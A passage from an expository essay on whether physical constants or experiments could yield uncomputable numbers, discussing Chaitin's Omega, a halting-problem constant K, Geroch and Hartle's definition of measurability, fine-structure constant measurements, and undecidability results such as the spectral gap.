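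Conversely, even if we know which programs of up to N bits halt, we may not know a single bit of Omega, as *Incompleteness, Complexity, Randomness and Beyond* explains. Longer programs also contribute to the sum, and their contributions can carry over into the early digits. *Computing A Glimpse of Randomness* found all halting programs of up to 84 bits for one particular machine, but getting the first 64 bits of its Omega also required proving a limit on how much the longer programs could add.

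Omega has the same drawback as the count. *Irreducible Complexity in Pure Mathematics* points out that the time until the running total has the first N bits right grows faster than any computable function of N. A physical constant equal to K would therefore require more measurement, and one equal to Omega would require more computing. The first thousand answers take about 478 decimal places of K and almost no calculation. Settling a thousand programs with Omega takes at least ten bits, or about three decimal places, and somewhat more on a realistic machine because not every string of bits is a program. But the technician would then have to run programs for a time that no general formula can bound.

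### From a number to a constant of nature

The definitions of K and Omega do not involve physics. To show how a physical object could contain such a number, Chaitin imagines two metal rods. One is exactly a metre long. The length of the other, in metres, is a version of Borel's number that encodes the answer to every mathematical question. Anyone who could compare the rods with unlimited accuracy could learn all the answers. Chaitin treats this as an argument against the infinite divisibility of space.

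Geroch and Hartle's definition of a measurable number excludes specially prepared rods like these anyway, but it allows constants of nature.

The idea of getting uncomputable answers from physics is older than the version with a constant. Doyle (2002), in *What is Church's Thesis?*, a manuscript that had circulated privately since 1982, suggested that chemistry might be rich enough to provide them. He was thinking of Diophantine equations, which are polynomial equations to be solved in whole numbers, because no program can tell for every such equation whether it has a solution. Doyle suspected that a program could turn any of these equations into the design of a molecule that has an energy level in a certain range exactly when the equation has a solution. The answers would be spread over infinitely many molecules, and one would have to make and test a new one for each equation.

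Geroch and Hartle came closer in 1986 when they imagined a theory that predicts K as the result of an experiment and considered how physicists would test it. No algorithm can determine whether a reading is within a given distance of K, so each new level of accuracy would require new ideas about how to calculate the prediction. In the 1990s, Schiff's *Hamiltonian Systems as Machines Over the Reals* mentioned work with Hava Siegelmann on giving physical systems powers that Turing machines lack. The two built "external advice" into the systems, for example through coupling constants, which set the strengths of forces. The fine-structure constant is a coupling constant, but Schiff did not suggest that its actual value contains such advice.

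Shipman raised this possibility in September 1999 on an email list about the foundations of mathematics. The philosopher Jeff Ketland had asked him whether he had in mind a machine whose nth output digit shows whether the nth sentence of arithmetic is true. Shipman replied that, for example, one could conceive of an extension of quantum electrodynamics from which physicists could derive that the fine-structure constant is an uncomputable number like Omega. The "non-algorithmic machine" would then be a series of experiments that measure the constant more and more precisely. He saw no limit in principle on the precision, since the constant has no units, though each further digit would require observing many more events. In 2006, he made the same suggestion about the ratios between the masses of leptons, the family of particles that includes the electron.

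K would only have to be computable from the constant, which need not equal K or Omega. For example, the theory might imply that the constant is c + K/10¹², where c is a computable number. The technician would then need twelve more decimal places for each answer than if the constant were K itself.

The theory is essential to this proposal, because no one could determine which programs halt from a million digits of the fine-structure constant unless something connected the digits with programs. Pratt, another member of the list, had argued similarly that someone could scramble an uncomputable sequence by a computable rule, and that observers might not know the sequence's mathematical definition even if it has one. Shipman (1999), in *Church's Thesis*, answered that we could know of such a sequence only through a mathematical theory of physics, which would provide both the experiment and the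 definition.

Another correspondent objected that an experiment produces only finitely many digits, and that any finite string is computable. Shipman (1999), in *Application of reverse maths to theoretical physics*, replied that finitely many digits would be enough to reveal a mathematical fact that nobody could prove from ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which suffice for nearly all ordinary mathematics. Suppose the number being measured is uncomputable but has a mathematical definition. If ZFC proved the correct value of every digit, a program could find each one by searching through all proofs, and the number would be computable. So ZFC must leave some digits unsettled, and the experiment would reach the first of these after finitely many digits. Some program does print the same digits, but without the experiment nobody would know which one.

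Pratt also asked why Shipman needed an uncomputable number at all. Whether ZFC is consistent is a single yes-or-no question that ZFC cannot decide (if it is consistent), and one bit seems a much smaller requirement than an infinite sequence. Shipman (1999), in *Church's thesis*, said he could not think of a plausible way to get that bit from nature except as part of a general solution to the halting problem.

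A correspondent named Shapiro raised a more fundamental worry the following year. If a theory and a description of a machine let us calculate what the machine will do, then together they amount to an algorithm, and the machine's output is computable. Shipman (2000), in *physical computability*, responded that physical theories describe nature and do not automatically come with algorithms for making predictions. The theory would define the sequence, but one would have to build and run the machine to find out what it is. He added that he had described this scenario in a 1992 paper, *Aspects of Computability in Physics*.

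I think Shipman is right about this, and K shows why. Its definition takes one line, which a theory could include as easily as any other equation. Physicists could check the measured constant against K as long as they could work out which programs halt. Shipman observes in *Infinite sequences in the physical world* that measurements beyond that point would no longer test the theory but, if the theory is true, would become a source of mathematical knowledge.

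## How many digits could an experiment deliver, and at what cost?

If the fine-structure constant did encode K, today's best measurement of it would settle at most about nineteen programs. A team in Paris led by Saïda Guellati-Khélifa published that measurement in December 2020. *Physicists Nail Down the ‘Magic Number’ That Shapes the Universe* (Quanta Magazine, 2020) gives the result as 1/137.035999206, with a margin of error of 81 parts per trillion. Nobody appears to have improved on it since. *Probing the local dispersion of k-vectors in situ with a Bose-Einstein Condensate* (Gaudout, Debavelaere and colleagues, May 2026) still gives this margin for the Paris laboratory's latest result. The *Technical Proposal for the Atom Interferometer CERN Experiment (AICE) Facility* (August 2026) also treats the Paris value and a 2018 value from Berkeley as the two most precise that this kind of experiment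 has produced.

The Paris team measures how fast a rubidium atom recoils when it absorbs a photon. The physicists cool a cloud of atoms almost to absolute zero and let it fall through a vacuum chamber. Laser pulses put each atom into a superposition of two states, one kicked by a photon and one not, and later pulses bring the two back together. The harder the kick, the further out of step they are. This reveals the recoil speed, and from it the ratio of Planck's constant h to the atom's mass m. The fine-structure constant α then follows from

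α² = (2R/c) × (m/mₑ) × (h/m),

where c is the speed of light, mₑ is the electron's mass, and R is the Rydberg constant, which physicists know from the spectrum of hydrogen to about one part in a trillion.

The Paris result has an error of 81 parts per trillion, which is small enough to distinguish about 12 billion steps. That is about 33 bits, since 2³³ is 8.6 billion. Suppose physicists measured a constant equal to K with an error of 81 trillionths. To read the nth answer, they would need an error below 3⁻ⁿ/4, which is 215 trillionths for the nineteenth program and 72 trillionths for the twentieth. They could therefore read nineteen answers and would narrowly miss the twentieth. On most lists, the first nineteen programs would be so short that a person could settle them by inspection.

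Even nineteen is a generous estimate. The actual α is about 0.0073, so the Paris margin is about 6 × 10⁻¹³. If α were c + K/10¹², with c computable, the measurement would determine K only to within 0.6. K lies between 0 and ½ anyway, so the measurement would not settle even the first program.

The margin is also a standard deviation, not a guaranteed limit, and a measurement with purely random errors misses by more than one standard deviation about a third of the time. Allowing for five standard deviations would reduce the number of readable answers by only one. But the Berkeley team, which used caesium atoms, got 1/137.035999046, and according to *Lepton Magnetic Moments* (2026) the switch from caesium to rubidium moved the accepted value by 5.4 standard deviations. At least one of the teams has probably overlooked an error. The two values differ by 1.2 parts per billion, about fourteen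 times the Paris margin, and someone who did not know which to trust could read only seventeen answers.

Physicists know a related number, the electron's magnetic moment, more precisely. *Measured Lepton Magnetic Moments* (Gabrielse and Venanzoni, 2025) describes it as the most precisely measured property of any elementary particle. In its natural unit it is about 1.00116, with an error of roughly one part in 10¹³. This is about 43 bits, or 25 answers, and a new experiment aims for a tenfold improvement, which would add two more answers. However, the Standard Model of particle physics predicts the magnetic moment from α and other constants, so the moment could encode K only through one of them.

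### The cost of another digit

*New determination of the fine structure constant* (Bouchendira, Cladé and colleagues, 2010) reported the Paris group's margin as 660 parts per trillion, so the group gained three bits, or two answers, over the next ten years. By 2020 Guellati-Khélifa had worked on the experiment for 22 years, and the team's list of errors and uncertainties had 16 entries, including gravity and the rotation of the Earth. AICE, an experiment proposed for a 140-metre shaft at CERN, is eventually meant to reach 10 parts per trillion or better, which would add another three bits, or two answers.

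The simplest number to measure is a probability, because the technician only has to count. Suppose a particle decays in a certain way with probability p, and the technician watches N particles and reports the fraction that decay that way. The count has variance Np(1 − p), so the fraction has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/N), which is at most 1/(2√N). Each further bit of p requires halving the error, which takes four times as many particles.

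Shipman estimated that it takes about a trillion events to be confident of the first 20 bits of a frequency. This is consistent with the formula, which gives a standard deviation of at most 5 × 10⁻⁷ for a trillion events, about half of 2⁻²⁰. The number of events needed rises faster for K, because each further answer requires three times the accuracy and so nine times as many events. The first thousand answers would take about 10⁹⁵⁵ events.

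This calculation assumes that the errors are random, so that they average out. If each laser pulse pushes the atoms slightly less than the technician believes, averaging a trillion runs does not reduce that error. Gaudout and colleagues are studying an error of this kind by moving a tiny, extremely cold cloud of atoms across the laser beam to map how the push varies. Such errors can go unnoticed for years. The *CODATA Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical Constants* (2024) reports that the Paris group's 2020 value differs from one of the group's earlier values by 2.4 standard deviations. The group thinks newly identified effects of this sort could explain the gap.

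A number is measurable only if a single finite set of instructions works for every allowed error. In practice, no such instructions exist for α. Each gain in accuracy has required someone to discover a new source of error and find a way around it, much as the employee who judges programs keeps needing new methods. Physicists infer that α is measurable by using an idealised theory in which the list of sources of error is finite.

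A good design can at least deliver each additional bit with less work than counting requires. In the AICE experiment's basic configuration, the signal grows in proportion to the number of photon kicks that separate the two states of each atom. If the noise stays the same, twice as many kicks give one more bit. The work then doubles with each bit instead of quadrupling, but it still grows exponentially.

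### Experiments as oracles

In *Three forms of physical measurement and their computability*, Beggs, Costa and Tucker (2014) calculate the time such measurements take, using their model in which a Turing machine consults the apparatus as its oracle. The machine chooses a test value, and an interface sets up the equipment with it. The machine then waits up to some time limit for a result and uses the outcome to choose the next value. Each query takes as long as the experiment does, whereas a textbook oracle answers in a single step.

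Their collision experiment, in which the machine fires a particle of known mass m at a resting particle of unknown mass μ, shows what this means. If the fired particle arrives at 1 metre per second and the collision is perfectly elastic, it leaves at a speed of |m − μ|/(m + μ). Suppose that both masses are between half a kilogram and a kilogram, and that there is a flag one metre away on either side. The time the particle takes to reach a flag is then

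t = (m + μ)/|m − μ| seconds,

which is between 1/|m − μ| and 2/|m − μ|. Beggs and colleagues give bounds of the same form with unspecified constants. If the masses differ by a thousandth of a kilogram, the machine waits about half an hour at most. Each time the difference halves, the wait doubles.

If the particle has not reached either flag after 2,000 seconds, the masses must be within a gram of each other, so an unfinished run still gives an approximation. The table compares this experiment with counting.

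| Accuracy in bits | Counting a billion events per second | One collision |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 millisecond | 17 to 34 minutes |
| 20 | 18 minutes | 12 to 24 days |
| 30 | 37 years | 34 to 68 years |
| 40 | 38 million years | 35,000 to 70,000 years |

The collision experiment shows which mass is larger, but other experiments give less information. Beggs and colleagues describe an electrical circuit that gives off heat in proportion to the square of the difference between a known and an unknown resistance. The heat shows that the resistances differ, but not which is greater. The machine can still narrow down the unknown value, because the heat decreases as the known resistance approaches it from either side. But when the difference halves, the circuit takes four times as long to give off the same amount of heat, so each bit takes as long as it does by counting.

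In a third type of experiment, the apparatus responds only when the test value is below the unknown one, so the technician can find better and better lower bounds but no upper bound. This would be useless for K, because a program can already approach K from below without any experiment. To get an upper bound, the technician would also need a theory that implied how quickly the apparatus responds to a given difference. If the apparatus had not responded after long enough, the technician could then conclude that the unknown value was not much higher than the test value.

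### What polynomial time allows

Beggs and colleagues measure the power of these machines by what they can do in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most a constant times a fixed power of the input length n. Computer scientists commonly treat problems solvable in polynomial time as feasible. If n is 1,000, a machine allowed n³ steps has a billion steps. At one step per second, that is enough to measure about 30 bits of an unknown mass, according to the table. In general, when each additional bit doubles the waiting time, a machine limited to nᵏ steps can measure about k × log₂ n bits.

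The theory of computation's standard way to describe this kind of help is a non-uniform complexity class, in which a program receives an extra string, called advice, along with its input. The advice must be the same for all inputs of the same length, but it doesn't have to be computable. The class P/poly contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time with advice at most polynomially long in n, the length of the input. P/log also requires polynomial time, but its advice can be only about as long as the logarithm of n.

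Even a little advice can let a program compute what no Turing machine can. Suppose a string of n ones represents the question of whether the nth program halts. Each length has only one question, so one bit of advice answers it. A physical quantity can supply this advice in its digits, but one number has to hold the advice for every length. If that number is K, the thousandth answer comes after the first 999, and the collision experiment would need far more than polynomial time to reach it.

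The usual solution is to make the questions longer, using a row of 2ᵏ ones to ask whether the kth program halts. An input of length n then requires only the first log₂ n digits of K. The time needed to read k digits grows roughly as 3ᵏ, which for k = log₂ n equals n to the power 1.58 and is therefore polynomial in n. A machine connected to a particle of mass K (with the scale adjusted to suit the apparatus) would therefore solve an uncomputable problem in polynomial time.

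Beggs and colleagues prove a general theorem of this kind for all three types of experiment. For any problem in one of the non-uniform classes they consider, there is a number x between 0 and 1 such that a Turing machine can solve the problem in polynomial time using an experiment that measures x. The apparatus must respond within a time limit that depends on the class.

The result is correct but easy to misread, because making the question longer doesn't reduce the time needed to answer it. The collision experiment would still take more than a trillion years to give the fortieth answer from K. That time counts as polynomial in the question's length only because the question is now written as a row of about a trillion ones. The theorem's claim is also only that a suitable x exists. Someone would have to supply a particle with exactly that mass, which Geroch and Hartle's definition rules out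 unless the mass is a constant of nature.

### Do physical quantities have infinitely many digits?

Some systems in classical mechanics would deliver digits in far fewer steps. *Indeterminism in Physics, Classical Chaos and Bohmian Mechanics* (Gisin 2019) describes a system whose state is a number x between 0 and 1. At every step x doubles, and if the result is 1 or more, the system subtracts 1. In binary, this removes the first digit and moves the others one place left. A technician who recorded at each step whether x was in the left or right half of the range would read off the digits of the starting value one by one, so the thousandth digit would take a thousand steps rather than 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

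In a real system, however, disturbances would also double at each step. A disturbance of one ten-billionth would affect the first digit after about 33 steps, and from then on the technician would be reading noise. Gisin makes a more basic objection. He argues that the billionth digit of the starting value has no physical meaning.

Gisin argues that storing a bit takes some space, so a finite volume can hold only finitely many bits. He also cites the Bekenstein bound, a result from gravitational physics, according to which packing too much information into a volume would create a black hole. But almost every real number contains infinite information, since no program can generate its digits. He concludes that the position of a marble's centre of mass cannot be a real number in the mathematical sense. He proposes a version of classical mechanics with the same equations and predictions as the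 standard theory, but in which the distant digits of a quantity have no values at first and acquire them at random over time.

In *Physics without Determinism*, Del Santo and Gisin (2019) reject what they call the principle of infinite precision. This is the assumption that every physical quantity has an actual value with infinitely many digits, and that observers can learn as many of those digits as they like, even if they can never learn all of them. They quote Max Born, who argued in 1955 that a length of exactly π centimetres would have a physical meaning only if one could distinguish it, for every n, from a length of π centimetres cut off after n decimals. No experiment can do this, because one can always choose an n beyond its accuracy.

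Choosing a replacement for the real numbers is harder. Del Santo and Gisin consider cutting off every quantity after a fixed number of digits, but this would require a new universal constant, and the cut-off would depend on the choice of units. Using only fractions would exclude a perfect square with sides of length 1, since its diagonal is √2. They also consider allowing only computable numbers and replacing the rest with random ones, but admit this might look ad hoc, because it removes exactly the numbers that cause trouble. They prefer a version of Gisin's numbers with undetermined digits.

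One reply is that experiment establishes none of this. Gisin presents his theory as empirically equivalent to the standard one and concedes that people may prefer to postulate that real numbers are physically significant. Born's point is also limited, because although no single measurement can rule out every truncation of π, for each n a fine enough measurement would distinguish π from its first n decimals. Geroch and Hartle's definition requires no more than that.

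The argument from storage also applies less clearly to constants than to marbles. A marble's position belongs to an object in a particular place, whereas a constant of nature is the same everywhere, and nothing suggests that any volume of space has to store it. Gisin still wants all the parameters of his theory, not only positions, to contain finite information. For constants, he could argue instead that physicists should not assume information exists if nobody can access it. But if a technician could read one digit of K after another, that information would be accessible, though reading it would take resources.

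K also violates this standard only mildly. Its digits contain an infinite amount of information, but so little per digit that a ten-bit count can replace the first thousand. Omega has no such redundancy, so a strict limit on information would exclude it much sooner than K.

Piccinini, in *Real Numbers and Hypercomputation*, raises an objection that holds whether or not quantities have infinitely many digits. He defends a version of the physical Church-Turing thesis which claims that Turing machines can compute whatever physical systems can compute. If positions are real numbers, almost all of them are uncomputable, so an object that merely moves turns one uncomputable number into another. Piccinini thinks refuting the thesis cannot be this easy. On his account, a quantity matters to computation only if a human observer can use it to learn the values of a function that someone has specified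 independently of the process.

Corey Maley replied that nobody can observe all the digits of π either, although it is computable. He also warned against defining "observable" so narrowly that uncomputable inputs become impossible by definition. Another commenter asked whether Piccinini's conditions would rule out any evidence that nature is continuous. Piccinini answered that they restrict what counts as computation, not what counts as evidence. He knew of no direct test of continuity. Physicists can only check whether theories that imply continuity fit the evidence better than theories that exclude it.

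His requirement excludes the moving object but not K. The question of whether the nth program halts can be stated without mentioning any experiment, and an observer could learn the answer from a finite reading of a constant equal to K.

Visser (2012), in *Which number system is "best" for describing empirical reality?*, suggests a more direct argument against uncomputable quantities. He describes an experiment as an algorithm that uses finite resources, is applied to the universe, and returns a result of finite precision. He thinks this points towards the computable numbers, though he makes no firm recommendation. The inference is doubtful, because an algorithm applied to the universe may receive information from it, and results of finite precision can still approach an uncomputable number.

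### Three senses of "in principle"

Whether a technician could measure K "in principle" depends on how much we idealise. In Geroch and Hartle's sense, which applies within an idealised theory, the technician has unlimited time and materials, and the theory is exactly true. A theory that predicted K as the value of a constant could make K measurable in this sense, despite the 81 parts per trillion and the exponential growth in the resources required.

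Within known physics, the phrase also requires that nothing in nature limits the number of digits. Shipman points out that the uncertainty principle sets no limit on numbers without units, such as probabilities and ratios of masses, but other limits are possible. Visser notes that the observable universe is about 10⁶⁰ times as large as the Planck length, the scale at which physicists expect ordinary ideas of distance to fail. If shorter distances have no meaning, no ratio of lengths has more than about 60 meaningful decimal places. He estimates that spacetime would then contain about 10²⁴⁰ distinct points. A technician who could count one event at each point would know a probability to about 120 decimal places, enough for the first 250 answers from K.

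Present theory may also limit the number of digits. According to the AICE proposal, the formula that connects α with the electron's magnetic moment is an asymptotic series, so adding terms improves the result only up to a point. Physicists who relied on that formula alone could not determine α to unlimited accuracy, however precisely they measured the magnetic moment.

If resources are finite, "what observation can determine" means what people could measure with the time, energy and equipment they might actually have. For α, that is 33 bits today and perhaps 36 or 37 if the AICE experiment succeeds. Counting a billion events per second since the Big Bang would have given about 44 bits.

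If either of the last two senses sets a maximum number of digits, a program can store every digit that anyone could ever measure, and the contrast between measurable and computable numbers disappears. The contrast may still be meaningful, because computability is an idealisation too. A computer with fixed limits on time and memory could handle only finitely many inputs, and a large enough lookup table would cover those too. It would be unfair to allow the computer unlimited tape while limiting the technician to 33 bits. Geroch and Hartle's comparison is fair because it gives both unlimited time and materials, but people might never be able to use a constant that is measurable in their sense to find out whether the twentieth program halts.

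## Do theories of physics contain measurable numbers that cannot be computed?

Theories of physics probably don't contain measurable numbers that cannot be computed, if we set aside the constants whose values the theories leave open. A technician's work in a laboratory is a physical process, so if a program can predict physical processes, it can also predict what the technician will write down.

### Simulating the technician

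Suppose a theory's predictions are computable in the following sense. Given a description of an experiment, a finite length of time and an allowed error, one program can calculate the outcome that the theory implies to within that error. Let w be any number that is measurable in the theory. Then a program can compute w like this:

1. It contains the technician's instructions, which are finite.
2. Given an allowed error, it picks raw materials of the kind the instructions call for. A finite description of them is enough, because the materials are unprepared and the instructions have to work with any suitable batch.
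3. It simulates the technician following the instructions for that error until the simulated technician writes down a fraction. This must happen eventually, because w is measurable.
4. It prints the fraction and stops. The fraction is within the allowed error of w, so w is computable.

A simulated pointer may stop so close to the midpoint between two marks that the program cannot determine which one the technician will record. But a real technician might record either, and the instructions have to lead to an acceptable result in both cases, so the program can use either mark.

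Together with the earlier proof that every computable number is measurable, this means that the measurable numbers and the computable numbers are the same in any theory that has computable predictions and allows people to build computers.

Geroch and Hartle support the premise by pointing to the differential equations central to the familiar theories, which computers can solve in small steps. For example, let a quantity start at 1 and grow at a rate per second equal to its current value, so that it reaches e after one second. A program can divide the second into n steps and multiply by 1 + 1/n at each. The result falls short of e by less than 3/(2n), so 150 steps are enough for an error below one hundredth. This makes e computable, because the program can calculate in advance how many steps a given accuracy needs. Geroch and Hartle think that a similar argument works for fields governed by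 hyperbolic equations, which describe influences that travel at a finite speed, although the technician then needs a lot of control over the initial conditions. Their argument generalises from examples and does not prove the premise for all of physics.

The premise would fail if a law of nature contained an uncomputable number such as K. If the theory has a free constant, such as the fine-structure constant α, the argument shows only that the measurable numbers are computable relative to that constant, so any uncomputability in them would have to come from the constant.

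### Random outcomes

Quantum mechanics usually gives only probabilities for individual outcomes. *Physical Computability Theses*, by Copeland and Shagrir, cites Alonzo Church's 1940 proof that an infinite, genuinely random sequence is never computable. Suppose a technician sends photons at a half-silvered mirror and writes 1 for each that passes through and 0 for each that bounces off. If the list went on forever and was truly random, no program could produce it. But the number with those binary digits isn't measurable either. A second technician following the same instructions would get a different list, so they don't determine a number.

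They do determine a probability, which technicians can estimate by counting. The estimate is then within the allowed error only most of the time. Geroch and Hartle's definition makes no provision for bad luck, so suppose we relax it and require an acceptable result with a probability of at least 99%. Any number that is measurable in this sense is still computable, as long as the probabilities are:

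- The program sets the simulated technician an error a third as large as the one allowed, and calculates how likely each possible report is.
- It searches for a fraction r such that the reports within two thirds of the allowed error of r have a total probability of more than one half. The search succeeds, because any fraction close enough to w will do.
- Reports within a third of the allowed error of w have a total probability of at least 99%. The two groups must therefore share a report, which puts r within the allowed error of w.

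In *Computability in Quantum Mechanics*, Myrvold shows that a quantum state changes over time in a computable way if the operator for its energy is computable in a suitable sense. The probability that a measured quantity lies in a given range is also computable, as long as neither end of the range is one of the quantity's eigenvalues, which are isolated values such as the energy levels of an atom.

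If an end of the range falls exactly on an eigenvalue, the probability can be uncomputable. Myrvold describes a computable state and a computable quantity for which the probability of a result strictly between 0 and 1 is an uncomputable number. If the range also includes 0, the probability is exactly 1. The uncomputability comes from the probability of getting exactly 0, and an instrument with any error could not distinguish 0 from values just above it.

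### A sum over four-dimensional spaces

Geroch and Hartle's own candidate for an uncomputable measurable number comes from quantum gravity, the unfinished project of combining gravity with quantum mechanics. In one approach, physicists predict the value of a quantity A by averaging it over every possible closed four-dimensional geometry G:

⟨A⟩ = Σ A[G] e^(−I[G]) / Σ e^(−I[G]).

Here I[G], the action, is a number calculated from the geometry, and it determines how much weight the geometry gets.

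One way to define these sums precisely is to build the geometries from 4-simplices, the four-dimensional counterparts of triangles and tetrahedra. Each 4-simplex has five corners. Six points joined in every possible way give 15 edges, 20 triangles, 15 tetrahedra and six 4-simplices, which together form a four-dimensional sphere. For n points, a program could list all the ways of joining them, discard those that do not form a proper space, and average over the possible edge lengths. Adding up the results gives an approximation ⟨A⟩ₙ, and ⟨A⟩ is the limit as n grows, if that limit exists.

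The same space can appear on the list many times, built in different ways, but the sum should count it only once. Mathematicians have proved that no program can determine, for every pair of such spaces, whether they have the same topology (roughly, whether you could stretch and bend one into the other). The obvious program for calculating ⟨A⟩ₙ therefore fails.

Geroch and Hartle are careful not to claim more than this. They point out that their number M is computable even though the obvious way to calculate it fails. Even if the approximations were uncomputable, their limit might be computable. Physicists might also decide to count the duplicates, which would remove the difficulty. Nobody knows how to instruct a technician to measure an average over whole universes, and the final theory of quantum gravity may look nothing like this sum.

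For any fixed n, there are only finitely many ways of joining the points, so a finite table could record which of them are duplicates. Each ⟨A⟩ₙ is therefore computable by itself, provided that the averages over edge lengths are. The theorem only casts doubt on whether a single program can compute ⟨A⟩ₙ for every n. The limit as n grows could be an uncomputable number, but nobody has shown that it is.

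### A wave that focuses on K

In 1981, Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards proved that the equation for ordinary waves in three dimensions can turn computable initial conditions into an uncomputable result. A simplified construction with K shows how this can happen.

Suppose that waves travel at speed 1, that the field is momentarily at rest, and that its initial strength f(r) depends only on the distance r from a central point. The strength at the centre at time t is then

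f(t) + t × f′(t),

where f′ is the slope of f. At time 1, the strength at the centre depends on how steep the initial wave was at distance 1, not only on how strong it was there.

Let f be a sum of ripples, one for each n such that the nth program halts. The ripple for n passes through zero at distance 1 with a slope of 3⁻ⁿ, and its height is at most 3⁻ⁿ/2ˢ, where s is the number of steps the program takes to halt. The slopes at distance 1 add up to K, so the strength at the centre at time 1 is exactly K. But f is computable, for the same reason as M, because programs that halt very late contribute ripples too low to affect an approximation of f.

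This doesn't make K measurable. A technician can produce the initial wave only approximately, and a stray ripple with a height of one thousandth and a slope of 1 would change the reading at the centre by 1, which is twice the largest value K could have. The technician would therefore have to control the wave's slope as well as its height, but the correct slope at distance 1 is K, so the technician would need to know K already. Geroch and Hartle rejected the viscous-fluid measurement of e to the power K for the same reason.

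Myrvold argues that this is typical. In 1983 Pour-El and Richards proved that, under mild conditions, a linear equation of this sort turns computable data into computable solutions exactly when the solutions depend continuously on the data. Experimenters also need continuity, because a quantitative prediction is useful only if small changes in the data make small changes in the result. Myrvold calls this the principle of regularity. For these linear equations, then, nobody could test the uncomputable predictions. Myrvold also found no regular prediction of quantum mechanics that was uncomputable given computable data.

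Myrvold also warns that researchers may have found uncomputability only where there is a discontinuity because that is the easiest place to look. He adds that a nonlinear equation might have solutions that depend continuously on the data although no program can calculate how accurate the data must be. Its predictions could then be regular but uncomputable. He therefore considers a nonlinear modification of quantum mechanics a plausible place to look for uncomputable laws.

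Traub is less worried in *Non-Computability and Intractability*, because uncomputability never affects any fixed finite number of digits and so cannot stop physicists from comparing a theory with an experiment. The amount of computation each digit requires is a more serious obstacle. He also reports that every linear problem with this kind of discontinuity becomes well behaved on average if the initial conditions are drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution.

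Traub's point about digits would apply just as well to a constant equal to K, so it supports the claim that uncomputable numbers do little practical harm, not the claim that physics has none. The result about averages may help explain why physicists do not run into such waves by accident. It does not cover waves designed on purpose, but the difficulty of controlling the slope already addresses those.

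### Undecidable families

Many recent results about undecidability in physics concern questions with no limit on time or size. Quanta Magazine's *‘Next-Level’ Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability* describes an imaginary pinball machine that Cris Moore designed in 1990. The ball's exact starting position encodes the tape of a Turing machine, and the bumpers shift and rewrite the digits as the ball bounces. The ball leaves the box if and only if the computation halts, so no program can determine whether it will leave for every arrangement of bumpers and every starting position. In *Two-Dimensional Billiards Are Turing Complete* (2025), Miranda and Ramos show that a ball moving on a flat table can also simulate a Turing machine. No algorithm can determine in every case whether the ball will reach a given region, or whether a table allows paths that repeat. Miranda and other colleagues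 had proved a similar result in 2021 about whether an object drifting in an idealised fluid ever reaches a particular spot.

Myrvold regards uncomputability of this kind as routine. We can calculate where the ball will be after any given number of bounces, but the undecidable question concerns its entire future. Watching the ball does not answer that question either, just as running a program does not settle whether it halts.

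The spectral gap of a material is the energy needed to lift it out of its lowest energy state. If any amount of energy will do, however small, the material is gapless. In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Pérez-García and Michael Wolf proved that no algorithm can determine for every material whether it has a gap. They constructed imaginary materials whose lowest energy state contains all the steps of a computation at once, and arranged the forces so that the gap depends on whether the computation halts. In *Uncomputability and physical law*, Lloyd (2013) describes his 1992 argument about a quantum computer with a clock. If the program halts, the computer passes through finitely many states and has separate energy levels. If it never halts, the clock ticks forever and the energy levels merge into a continuous range.

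An undecidable family of materials is not itself an uncomputable measurable number. For each single material, as for any single yes-or-no question, some program gives the right answer, and physicists may well be able to calculate the gap of copper. We could combine the answers for the whole family into one uncomputable number, as K does for programs. But to measure that number, technicians would have to determine from finite samples whether infinitely large materials have gaps. A program can calculate the energy levels of a finite sample. If there were a computable rule for how large the sample must be, the program could use it to decide every case, which Cubitt and his colleagues proved impossible.

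### A phase transition at Omega

The model in *Chaitin Phase Transition* (Purcell, Li and Cubitt, 2024) appears to contain a single uncomputable number, Omega, that an experiment could find. As one parameter changes, the material in the model switches phase only once, exactly at Omega. In an earlier model, from *Uncomputability of Phase Diagrams* (Bausch, Cubitt and Watson, 2019), the material switches infinitely many times, in a pattern that reflects which programs halt.

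The model is a square grid of quantum particles that interact only with their neighbours, in the same way everywhere. The strength of the interaction depends on a parameter φ between 0 and 1. On an infinitely large grid, the material is gapless if φ is below Omega and has a gap if φ is at least Omega. A property of the individual particles also has an average of 0 in the gapless phase and 1 in the gapped phase. Every number in the description except φ is computable. Without this restriction the result would be trivial, because one could shift the parameter of an ordinary model with a phase transition by Omega.

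The material's lowest energy state encodes a computation that reads φ to a limited number of digits, runs programs to get a total that approaches Omega from below, and halts if this total is greater than φ. If φ is less than Omega, the computation halts on every large enough patch of the grid, which lowers the energy enough to change the phase. If φ is Omega or more, the computation never halts, however large the patch.

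The simulation argument implies that if the laws are computable, a technician could not find an uncomputable number by turning a dial and watching for the change. The theorem seems to provide such a number only if we overlook the size of the grid. Scientific American's *Math and Physics Can't Prove All Truths* describes the grid as finite, but the theorem is about the limit of infinitely large grids.

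Suppose the technician sets φ to 0.7 and tests a finite sample. If the sample is in the gapless phase, Omega must be greater than 0.7. If it is in the other phase, either Omega is 0.7 or less, or the sample was too small for the computation to halt. To measure Omega to within an allowed error, the technician would need to know how large the sample must be. No program can calculate this size for every allowed error, because such a program could be used to compute Omega by simulating samples of that size at different settings. The size needed grows faster than any computable function of the number of digits wanted.

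A small sample need not show how a larger one will behave. In *Uncomputably Complex Renormalisation Group Flows* (2021), Watson, Onorati and Cubitt study the original spectral-gap model at larger and larger scales. If the encoded program halts, the material behaves one way up to a certain scale and then changes. Finding that scale is at least as hard as finding how long the program runs.

Omega is therefore not measurable by this method. Purcell and colleagues themselves include finite-sized experiments among the methods that cannot determine the transition point precisely. The technician gets only lower bounds, which a program can supply without any experiment. If we weakened the definition of "measurable" to match computability in the limit, Omega would be measurable, but it is also computable in the limit.

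### The physical Church-Turing thesis

The simulation argument depends on a premise about nature, and philosophers discuss premises of this kind under the name of the physical Church-Turing thesis. The original thesis of Church and Turing was about what a person can calculate by following rules, so it implies nothing about what other physical processes can do. Piccinini distinguished a modest form of the physical thesis from a bold one, and Copeland and Shagrir formulate them as follows:

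- Modest: a Turing machine can compute every function that any physical computing system computes.
- Bold: a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified degree of accuracy.

They add a "super-bold" form, in which a program can also answer every question about a system's behaviour, including whether it will ever stop or repeat itself. The super-bold form entails the bold one, which entails the modest one. The billiard tables and spectral gaps are counterexamples to the super-bold form if such idealised systems count as physical, but they are not counterexamples to the bold form.

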